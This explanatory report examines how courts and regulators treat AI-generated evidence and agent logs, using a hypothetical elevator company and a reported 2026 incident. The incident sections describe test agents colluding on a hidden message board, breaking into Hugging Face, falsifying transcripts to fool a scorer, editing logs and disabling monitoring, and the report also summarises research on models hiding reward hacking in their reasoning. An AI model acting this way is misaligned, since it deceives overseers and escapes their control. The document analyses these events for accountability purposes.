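Neither version would have covered most of the records from the elevator company's meeting. Both apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and writing down what people say takes no expertise. The covered and uncovered records would probably divide as follows.

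| AI output, offered without an expert | Would Rule 707 have applied? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of clear speech | Probably not | An ordinary listener could write it |
| Match between a voice on the recording and a stored voiceprint | Probably | Measuring voices takes technical knowledge |
| Summary listing decisions and tasks | Probably not | Any note-taker could prepare it |
| Summary stating what caused the sensor to fail | Probably | An engineer would need expertise to say so |
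| Log entry showing a changed interval | Probably not | It reports an event and gives no opinion |
| The agent's conclusion that six-monthly inspections are safe | Probably | It is a technical judgment |

Under the rule, courts would therefore have had to rely on authentication rules and cross-examination of the people who were there to catch plausible errors in transcribing ordinary speech, the main risk in AI transcripts.

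The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting of all the federal rules, sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. The next step was a symposium in October 2026 on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers. The symposium has not led to a new rule, and the project may still be shelved. Law360 attributes the deadlock partly to concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Before the symposium, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect.

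According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule directly stops a witness from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, then using the existing exceptions to decide which of them to admit.

This has an advantage over Rule 707 because it doesn't depend on whether the output resembles expert opinion, so it could cover an ordinary AI summary. But it could also make routine agent logs harder to use. The company would have to show that its log qualified for the business records exception before using it to prove that the agent had changed the schedule. The passenger might be able to use the log more easily if courts treated it as the company's own statement.

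### State rules and other countries

Bellin notes that the states have not agreed on a solution either. No state appears to have a rule like Rule 707 in force. Louisiana has gone further than most by requiring lawyers, since August 2025, to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. That duty is aimed at forgeries and doesn't cover how a judge should treat a genuine but inaccurate AI summary.

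Ontario may act sooner than the US federal courts. Its Civil Rules Committee is preparing rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

In English civil cases, a judge can't exclude a transcript merely because it is hearsay. Parliament abolished that ground in 1995, and judges now decide how much weight the evidence deserves. An English judge could therefore read the elevator company's AI summary without first finding a hearsay exception, but give it little weight if the recording was available. Courts in Germany and France also generally weigh evidence freely.

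English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This helps anyone relying on an agent log, but it can also lead courts to trust faulty data. Prosecutors used such data from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. A defendant who wants to rebut the presumption needs records of the system's faults, which are usually held by the organisation that runs it. In 2025 the government asked for views on changing how criminal courts treat evidence from software.

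## What do agent logs record, and who must keep them?

An agent log can prove only what someone set the software up to record. Formats vary widely, and a sparse log might contain nothing but the agent's final message and the time. A fuller log of the elevator company's agent, on the evening of the meeting about the door sensor, could look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
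| 18:00:00 | Task started | User: the service manager's account. Model: the vendor's version 4.1.2. Instruction: "Every evening, carry out the maintenance tasks in new meeting summaries" |
| 18:00:04 | Document read | AI summary of the door-sensor meeting, version 1 |
| 18:00:09 | Tool called | Maintenance system: look up the inspection interval. Result: 12 months |
| 18:00:15 | Tool called | Maintenance system: change the interval to 6 months for 412 doors |
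| 18:00:21 | Result | 409 doors changed, 3 rejected |
| 18:00:21 | Human approval | None. Company settings did not require it |

The maintenance system rejected the change for three doors, so the shorter interval never applied to them. If one of those doors injured the passenger, the company has a much weaker claim that it responded to the fault. A log of only the attempted changes would not have shown the rejections.

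### What an investigator learns from each field

| Field | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | What happened first, and what did people know by then? | Nobody can say whether the agent acted before or after a warning |
| User | On whose authority did the agent act? | The change can't be traced to a person or department |
| Model version | Which software acted? | A test on a newer model may prove little about the old one |
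| Instruction | Did the agent do what someone asked? | A bad order and a disobedient agent look the same |
| Documents read | What information did the agent have? | An error that began in the summary looks like the agent's own |
| Tool called | What did the agent try to do? | Only the agent's description of its work remains |
| Result | What actually changed? | A failed attempt looks like a success |
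| Human approval | Did a person check the action first? | The company can't show that anyone was supervising |

Some log fields can fail to show who used the agent or what it read. Many companies run agents under a shared account, so the user field might contain "maintenance-bot" instead of a person's name. A log may also hold only a link to the summary the agent read. If the notetaker deletes the summary after 90 days, the link no longer works by the time of the accident. Saving a copy of the summary in the log solves that problem, but the copy may include legal advice.

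An approval entry should identify who approved the action and show what that person saw. If a manager approved changes to 412 doors two seconds after the request appeared, the timing suggests that the manager did not read the request.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

An investigation in the summer of 2026 depended on agent logs that lacked some of these fields. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

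They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators relied mainly on two sets of records:

- a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning

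The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR therefore estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Its hour-by-hour account of the attack is probably sound, but a lawyer could not rely on it to prove that one action came a minute before another.

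METR knew the model version but could not put new questions to the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. The elevator company could have the same problem, because vendors retire old models and version 4.1.2 may no longer exist when the passenger's expert wants to test it.

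**Were the logs complete?** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That kind of search tends to miss agents that read the message board and did nothing wrong. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI supplied a larger set by searching for any agent that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts were missing a little of their agent's history, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, so the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

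The passenger's expert could run the same kind of test on the elevator company's log. The maintenance system should keep its own history of changes, and every change the agent made there should have a matching entry in the agent log.

At least 96 transcripts, or more than 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

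Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the full report, that agents edited some logs they could access, but that METR did not see them edit the source of the transcripts. An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, so a company should store the main copy where the agent has no access.

Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, often running to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). METR therefore had other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. METR also could not rule out that they had lied, since the same model had taken part in the break-in. An opponent in a lawsuit would strongly challenge the agents'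 work on both grounds.

### Why an agent's written reasoning is weak proof of its motives

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may store that text. The elevator company's agent might have written, "Engineering reports repeated sensor failures, so I will shorten the interval." This reasoning is also model output, and training usually rewards a model for getting the right result, not for explaining accurately how it got there. The stated reason may therefore be correct, incomplete, or plausible but wrong.

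In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once with a hint about the answer and once without. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a flaw it could exploit to score points. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

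These models are old, and the percentages may differ for newer ones. The researchers could detect the omissions because they compared the models' answers to the same question with and without the hint. An ordinary log covers only one run, so an investigator can't make that comparison from it.

Reasoning can still be useful evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitoring program caught much more cheating when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they penalised the model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

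Newer evidence comes from a real case of misbehaviour. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to obtain answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR, which had the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Either motive could lead to the same break-in, so it would be hard to identify the motive from a record of actions alone.

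METR's explanation is convincing largely because other evidence supports it. The agents had spent days working together on ways to fool the scorer, and many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so stolen solutions would not have helped them much.

The agents may also have been unusually frank. They wrote openly about faking transcripts, and one reasoned that its "thoughts aren't necessarily logged". METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. A model trained to expect a reader might write more guardedly.

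Outsiders often see less of the reasoning than METR did. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish thirty excerpts verbatim and required it to paraphrase the others. Several AI providers give ordinary customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the elevator company may never have had the full text.

An expert could better test why the company's agent shortened the interval by running the same model version many times with the original meeting summary and many times with the inspection task removed. If the agent shortened the interval only when the task was on the list, the task probably caused the change, whatever the agent wrote. This test needs the model version, the instruction and a copy of the summary, but not the agent's reasoning.

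### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A hash chain uses hash values to expose changes to the original log, not just differences between the original and a copy. Each entry carries a hash value, or fingerprint, that depends on its own content and on the fingerprint of the entry before it:

Fingerprint of entry n = H(content of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text that produces the same number.

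A toy version of the chain starts from zero. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits. Suppose someone at the elevator company later edits the log so that the agent appears to have left the interval at 12 months.

| Entry | Original value | Original fingerprint | Edited value | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
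| Old interval in months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New interval in months | 6 | 42 | 12 | 48 |
| Doors rejected | 3 | 29 | 3 | 47 |

The edit changes the fingerprints of the altered entry and the next one, even though the number of rejected doors in the next entry is unchanged. In a real log, it would change the fingerprint of every later entry. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the stored fingerprints no longer match.

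An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate and replace all the later fingerprints. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a time-stamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents, but a rewritten chain won't match the fingerprint the outsider holds. The same check detects entries being cut from the end of the log, as long as the outsider received a fingerprint after those entries were written.

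OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to systems that ran it. They could perhaps have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thought this unlikely but could not exclude it. If OpenAI had been sending daily fingerprints of the messages to a place the agents couldn't reach, investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the older ones.

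A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the elevator company's agent can also change the schedule through a second program that isn't connected to the logger, it may do so without creating an entry, and the log's entries will still form an unbroken chain. A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when it was recorded. The fake results in the OpenAI transcripts would have received valid fingerprints, because the agents falsified them before they entered the transcript. To find either problem, an investigator needs a separate record, such as the maintenance system's own history.

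### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products covered by Annex I.

- **Article 12** governs design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it.
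- **Article 19** applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same six-month minimum and notes that other legal requirements may also apply.

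Article 12 leaves most of the log's contents to the provider. It lists required fields only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't expressly require a record of the user's instruction, the model's reasoning or a person's approval. An investigator could therefore reconstruct far more from one compliant log than from another.

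These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for Annex III systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, is 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

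The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, will put AI in machines mainly under the EU's machinery regulation. The European Commission must add the AI Act's technical requirements and its Article 19 to that regulation. Article 26 isn't on the list of provisions to be added, so a factory that uses such a machine might not have the deployer's duty to keep logs.

If the elevator company sold its products in Europe, the maintenance agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it schedules technicians and isn't part of the elevator. An AI system inside the door sensor might count, because elevators have their own EU directive, listed in Annex I, and a sensor that stops doors from closing on people performs a safety function. The sensor might therefore need a log from August 2028, while the agent that decided how often to inspect it would not.

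An accident can take much longer than six months to happen and reach a court. Under a six-month rule, the company would have had to keep the log for only two months after the passenger's injury, although in the United States the accident would also have created a duty to preserve it. If the door had failed after eight months, the company could have deleted the log before anyone was hurt. By contrast, Article 18 makes providers keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could learn in detail how the system was designed but find no record of what it did on a particular evening.

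### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) increases a manufacturer's legal risk when a log is missing or withheld. It covers only products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An elevator installed in 2024 therefore stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone in 2028. The 1985 directive has no comparable rule on disclosure.

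Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case seek a court order for relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and other confidential information. The court can also require a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which could help a claimant who would otherwise receive four million raw log entries. A defendant can also obtain disclosure from the claimant.

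Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but requires courts to presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose under Article 9.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

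A defendant can rebut each presumption. The claimant must still prove the harm and show that the defect caused it, though Article 10 contains a separate presumption of causation where the harm is typical of the defect.

The rule on safety requirements connects the directive to the AI Act. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the example of a product that lacks a logging function the law requires. Once Article 12 applies, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk door sensor without this function could face a presumption that the sensor was defective.

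The directive is less clear about logs that no longer exist. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a company that deleted a log after six months, as the AI Act allows, no longer has it. Yet the claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Without the log, a claimant could turn to another part of Article 10, which lets a court presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Its usefulness will depend on how strictly national courts interpret "excessively difficult".

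### What California and New York require of AI developers

No general US law requires a private company to keep agent logs, although retention rules for broker-dealers and California's retention rules for hiring software could cover some of them. Two state laws apply specifically to developers of the most powerful models, but both focus on safety plans and incident reports.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

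The incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 53 does not specify what an agent log must contain or how long a developer must keep one, and it does not require the developer to attach the log to the report. Its closest provision to a retention rule requires a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the full version for five years.

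The definition of an incident also limits the reporting duty, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so the most relevant category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the OpenAI agents met these conditions, since METR found that they mostly aimed to deceive an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

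The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring logs, because it required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it does not require a step-by-step log of each agent's actions. Even the original duty concerned tests of a model before release, so it would have done little to document an agent at work in a customer's maintenance system.

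A developer can hardly write an accurate incident report without logs, so both laws indirectly encourage logging. But they let the developer decide what to record and when to delete it.

### California's suit over the same events

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without the monitoring it had promised. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

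The case against OpenAI now includes information that helped safety researchers understand the break-in. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the complaint describes about 1,200 agents on a message board and about 700 in the attack. METR had published the same figures in August, based on records from OpenAI. The complaint also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

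The logs also bear on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which METR had agreed not to investigate. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, OpenAI's systems recorded the break-in in detail as it happened, and nobody acted on the record. METR used those records to explain the agents' behaviour, but they also support the state's allegation that OpenAI could have noticed the attack and did not.

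The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may define incidents differently, and neither shows how many were serious. A consistent internal register would make such numbers easier to compare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

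California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. Bonta says the company answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Boone reports that a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet tested either account.

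OpenAI gave METR access on terms a litigant would not normally accept. They agreed on seven questions and a range of dates. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. In a lawsuit, the state can ask for the transcripts without accepting those limits, and a judge will settle any dispute over relevance, burden and trade secrets. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it cannot reasonably collect the transcripts, because it gave METR more than a thousand unredacted ones within about three weeks.

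## Does fear of lawsuits lead organisations to keep fewer records?

Fear of lawsuits leads some organisations to write less down. The best evidence comes from investigations of data breaches, where lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report. There is much less evidence about agent logs, which companies also need for their own purposes.

### Three ways to leave less evidence

An organisation that worries about its records can avoid creating them, delete them early or route them through lawyers, and the law treats these responses differently.

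The elevator company could avoid creating a record by leaving its notetaker off or setting its agent to log only errors. A zero data retention term has much the same effect on the AI provider's copy. This usually breaks no rule unless another law requires the record. EU law, for example, presumes that a product is defective if it lacks a mandatory logging function.

The company could lawfully shorten the notetaker's deletion period from 180 days to 14, as long as no retention rule covers the files and nobody expects a lawsuit. Keeping and deleting records both have drawbacks, as the two ATG rulings show. ATG had to pay legal costs over messages it lost, while the chairman of Empery's board was quoted from transcripts the board had kept.

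After the accident, the company could have its outside law firm hire the engineers who examine the door, and have them report only to the firm. There would still be a record, but the company could try to withhold it as privileged, and fewer of its own staff would see it.

A missing record doesn't prove that anyone feared a lawsuit. Companies also delete files to comply with privacy law or to limit what a hacker could steal, and some records are missing because nobody thought to keep them. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the people who decided not to keep records explained why.

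### A simple model of the decision

Suppose the elevator company is deciding whether to keep its agent's log for several years. If it cares only about its own costs, it will keep the log when

B + p × M > p × L + S

- B is the log's benefit to the company, for example in fixing faults.
- p is the chance of a lawsuit in which the log matters.
- M is what a missing log would cost the company in that lawsuit.
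- L is the liability that the log would add in that lawsuit.
- S is the cost of storage.

The figures below are invented. They assume a 5% chance of a suit and $4 million in added liability.

| | If a missing log costs nothing | If a missing log costs $3 million in a suit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the company | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected penalty avoided | $0 | $150,000 |
| **Total for keeping the log** | **$100,000** | **$250,000** |
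| Expected added liability | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Storage | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total against keeping it** | **$220,000** | **$220,000** |
| Decision | Discard | Keep |

Any penalty above $2.4 million would change the decision. But if the chance of a suit rose to 10%, the company would discard the log even with the $3 million penalty, because the expected cost would be $400,000 if it discarded the log and $420,000 if it kept it. As long as the penalty is smaller than the added liability, a company with more dangerous elevators has more reason to discard its log.

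Timing also affects the decision, because engineers usually look into a fault soon after it appears, while a lawsuit can come years later. Suppose a company gets $95,000 of a log's $100,000 benefit in the first 90 days, and any lawsuit comes after that. On day 91, keeping the log would bring another $5,000 in benefit and avoid $150,000 in expected penalties, but it would also carry $200,000 in expected liability, so the company would delete it. Fear of lawsuits is therefore more likely to make companies delete logs early than to stop them from logging at all.

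The $4 million figure is based on the assumption that the log would hurt the company, but a log can also clear it. If the log were equally likely to increase the company's liability by $4 million or reduce it by $3 million, it would add only $500,000 on average. Keeping the log would then cost $45,000, including storage, and the company would keep it even without the threat of a penalty.

The model leaves out the log's benefit to everyone else. A log can easily be worth keeping for the public even when it is not worth keeping for the company that holds it. Regulators and other companies that use the same agent could learn from the log, but the elevator company would receive none of that benefit. Much of what the company would pay in added liability would also go to people it had injured, so it is a cost to the company but not a loss to society as a whole.

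### Three rulings on data breach reports

After a hacking attack, a company usually hires outside specialists to find out what happened. Their report helps the company's technicians fix the weakness, but customers who sue can use it to prove that the company was careless. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) studies how lawyers deal with this conflict.

They describe a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One as the turning point. A hacker stole the data of 100 million of its customers. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm first. In it, Mandiant explained which defences had failed and what the bank should do next.

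In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists four factors that counted against work product protection:

- Mandiant had a long-standing relationship with the bank.
- It provided the same services under the law firm's agreement as under its earlier contract.
- The bank had classed its fee as a "business-critical" expense and not a legal one.
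- The bank had distributed the report widely and used it for business and regulatory purposes.

A district judge upheld the order on 25 June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A former client had sued the firm because his confidential information leaked after a cyberattack. The firm said it had run two investigations, one by its usual security vendor to keep the business running and another by the consultants Duff & Phelps to help its lawyers. Judge James Boasberg found little support for this account, because the usual vendor had apparently never produced any findings. Clark Hill had also shared the Duff & Phelps report with its IT staff and the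 FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security.

In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2021), the convenience store chain Rutter's lost partly because of its contract with the investigators, Kroll. The contract described the purpose of the investigation as finding out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. The magistrate judge reasoned that a company that did not yet know whether a breach had happened could not have been expecting a lawsuit over it. Rutter's vice president of technology had also testified that he was not contemplating lawsuits while Kroll investigated.

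These rulings apply the ordinary rule that work product protection does not cover documents a company would have produced anyway. But giving the report to the people who could fix the problem counted against Capital One and Clark Hill, so a company that wants to keep a report confidential has a reason to hide it from its own technicians.

### Investigators who were told not to write reports

Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues carried out 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with data breaches. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The lawyers included people from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers.

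None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer recalled that about 75% of investigations produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% produced none afterwards.

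Lawyers also changed the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs" and described asking them to leave out a list of nine recommended fixes. If the client adopted only three and one of the other six would have stopped a later attack, the list would be strong evidence of negligence.

Some lawyers argued that investigators could give the same advice orally, but the investigators were less satisfied with this. One pointed out that nobody can usefully read out 7,000 network addresses that a company needs to block, and that the employee who hears the advice may soon leave. Others said that IT departments use written recommendations to persuade senior managers to pay for better security.

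The records that remain may also be misleading. Several lawyers said they were more willing to commission a report when the company had good security and was attacked anyway, and less willing when the investigation revealed serious failures. Someone who studied only the written reports would therefore think corporate security is better than it is. A regulator that relied on companies' own reports about AI incidents could be misled in the same way.

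The cost model helps to explain these choices, but the person making them may not bear all the consequences. The company's own engineers might have decided differently from a breach lawyer, who gets little credit for preventing the next attack on the client and may get the blame if a report loses the client a lawsuit. Investigators depend on law firms for work, and one said that investigators are generally "a lot more afraid of the lawyers than the client".

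The interviews are good evidence that lawyers discourage written reports and that fear of disclosure is a major reason, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Schwarcz and colleagues say that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or definitively explain its causes. They contacted lawyers known for breach work and did not interview companies' general counsel. The comparison of practice before and after Capital One relies on lawyers' memories. Law firms that handle thousands of breaches for insurers at low hourly rates may also skip the report to save time and money.

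The same study found limited evidence that companies cut back on pre-breach security work such as risk assessments and simulated attacks. If fear of lawsuits alone drove their decisions, companies would avoid creating records of this work, because courts rarely protect them from disclosure. Some lawyers did tone down alarming assessments, and one asked investigators to leave a damning report in draft. But most interviewees thought the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk that an opponent would later use the documents.

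Agent logs probably have more in common with these routine security records than with breach reports, because a company creates them before anything goes wrong and uses them every day. Breach lawyers tried to prevent written conclusions but did not try to erase the underlying computer records. Schwarcz and colleagues note that event logs and other technical evidence of a breach are often available to plaintiffs anyway. After an AI agent causes harm, a company may therefore keep the log but avoid writing down what its engineers think went wrong.

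### Police reports without a first draft

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has given the clearest statement that a company designed an AI tool to keep fewer records. Its Draft One software writes a police report from the audio of an officer's camera. The officer then edits the text and copies it into the department's records system.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One did not save the AI's draft or the edited versions. StateScoop reports that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, leaving no record of which parts the AI had written. Suppose the AI misheard "he didn't have a knife" and the officer signed the report without correcting it. If the officer later gave a different account in court, the defence could not check whether the officer or the software had made the mistake. The officer could also blame the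 AI for a false statement the officer had added.

In remarks quoted by EFF, Axon's senior principal product manager for generative AI told a roundtable discussion that the company did not store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Such problems would fall on Axon's customers and on prosecutors, who must give the defence certain evidence before a trial.

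Axon's explanation is strong evidence of motive because it came from the company itself and concerned a specific feature. But it covers only one product, and the concern was about handing over documents in criminal cases, not about Axon paying damages. Fear of bad publicity can have a similar effect. EFF reports that when the police department in Frederick, Colorado, received a public records request about its AI reports, an administrator wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them".

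California responded by requiring police departments to keep the first draft of a report that an officer wrote with generative AI for as long as they keep the final report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025. It also requires a disclosure on every page of the report, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The California State Senate adds that the department must identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio the report was based on.

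The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI" (California Legislature). A defence lawyer can compare it with the signed report to see what the officer changed overall, but not the order of the edits or how long the officer spent on them.

The legislature also reduced the risk that a draft poses to the officer. Under amendments described in the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), a draft does not count as the officer's official statement. They also narrowed the audit trail requirements. The law makes the consequences of a missing record more serious and reduces some of the risk of keeping one. The duty to keep drafts applies only to law enforcement agencies, so the elevator company could still buy a tool that discards its drafts.

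### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chats show how a company can use a default setting to keep less evidence. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Google executives sent employees a confidential memo in 2008, when the company faced several legal and regulatory matters. In it, the executives told employees to think twice before writing about sensitive topics and said the company would set its chat tool to "off the record". The timing suggests that legal risk was part of the reason for the setting.

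By the time of its recent antitrust cases, Google was deleting chats after 24 hours unless someone had turned on chat history. The Justice Department (2023), which was suing Google over its search business, argued in a sanctions motion that the company should have suspended this deletion in mid-2019, when it reasonably anticipated the case. Google left employees to decide whether to save each chat, and few if any did. Turning history on saved only later messages, so earlier ones were still deleted.

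Judge James Donato, who heard the cases over Google's app store, wrote that Google was "perfectly free" to choose any retention period for its chats, in a ruling quoted by Courthouse News. But he criticised what the company did after its opponents sued. He concluded that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process" and ordered it to pay costs connected with the sanctions dispute, according to MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023). He later let the jury in Epic Games' case assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and Epic won. In an order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated the finding that Google had wilfully failed to preserve the chats.

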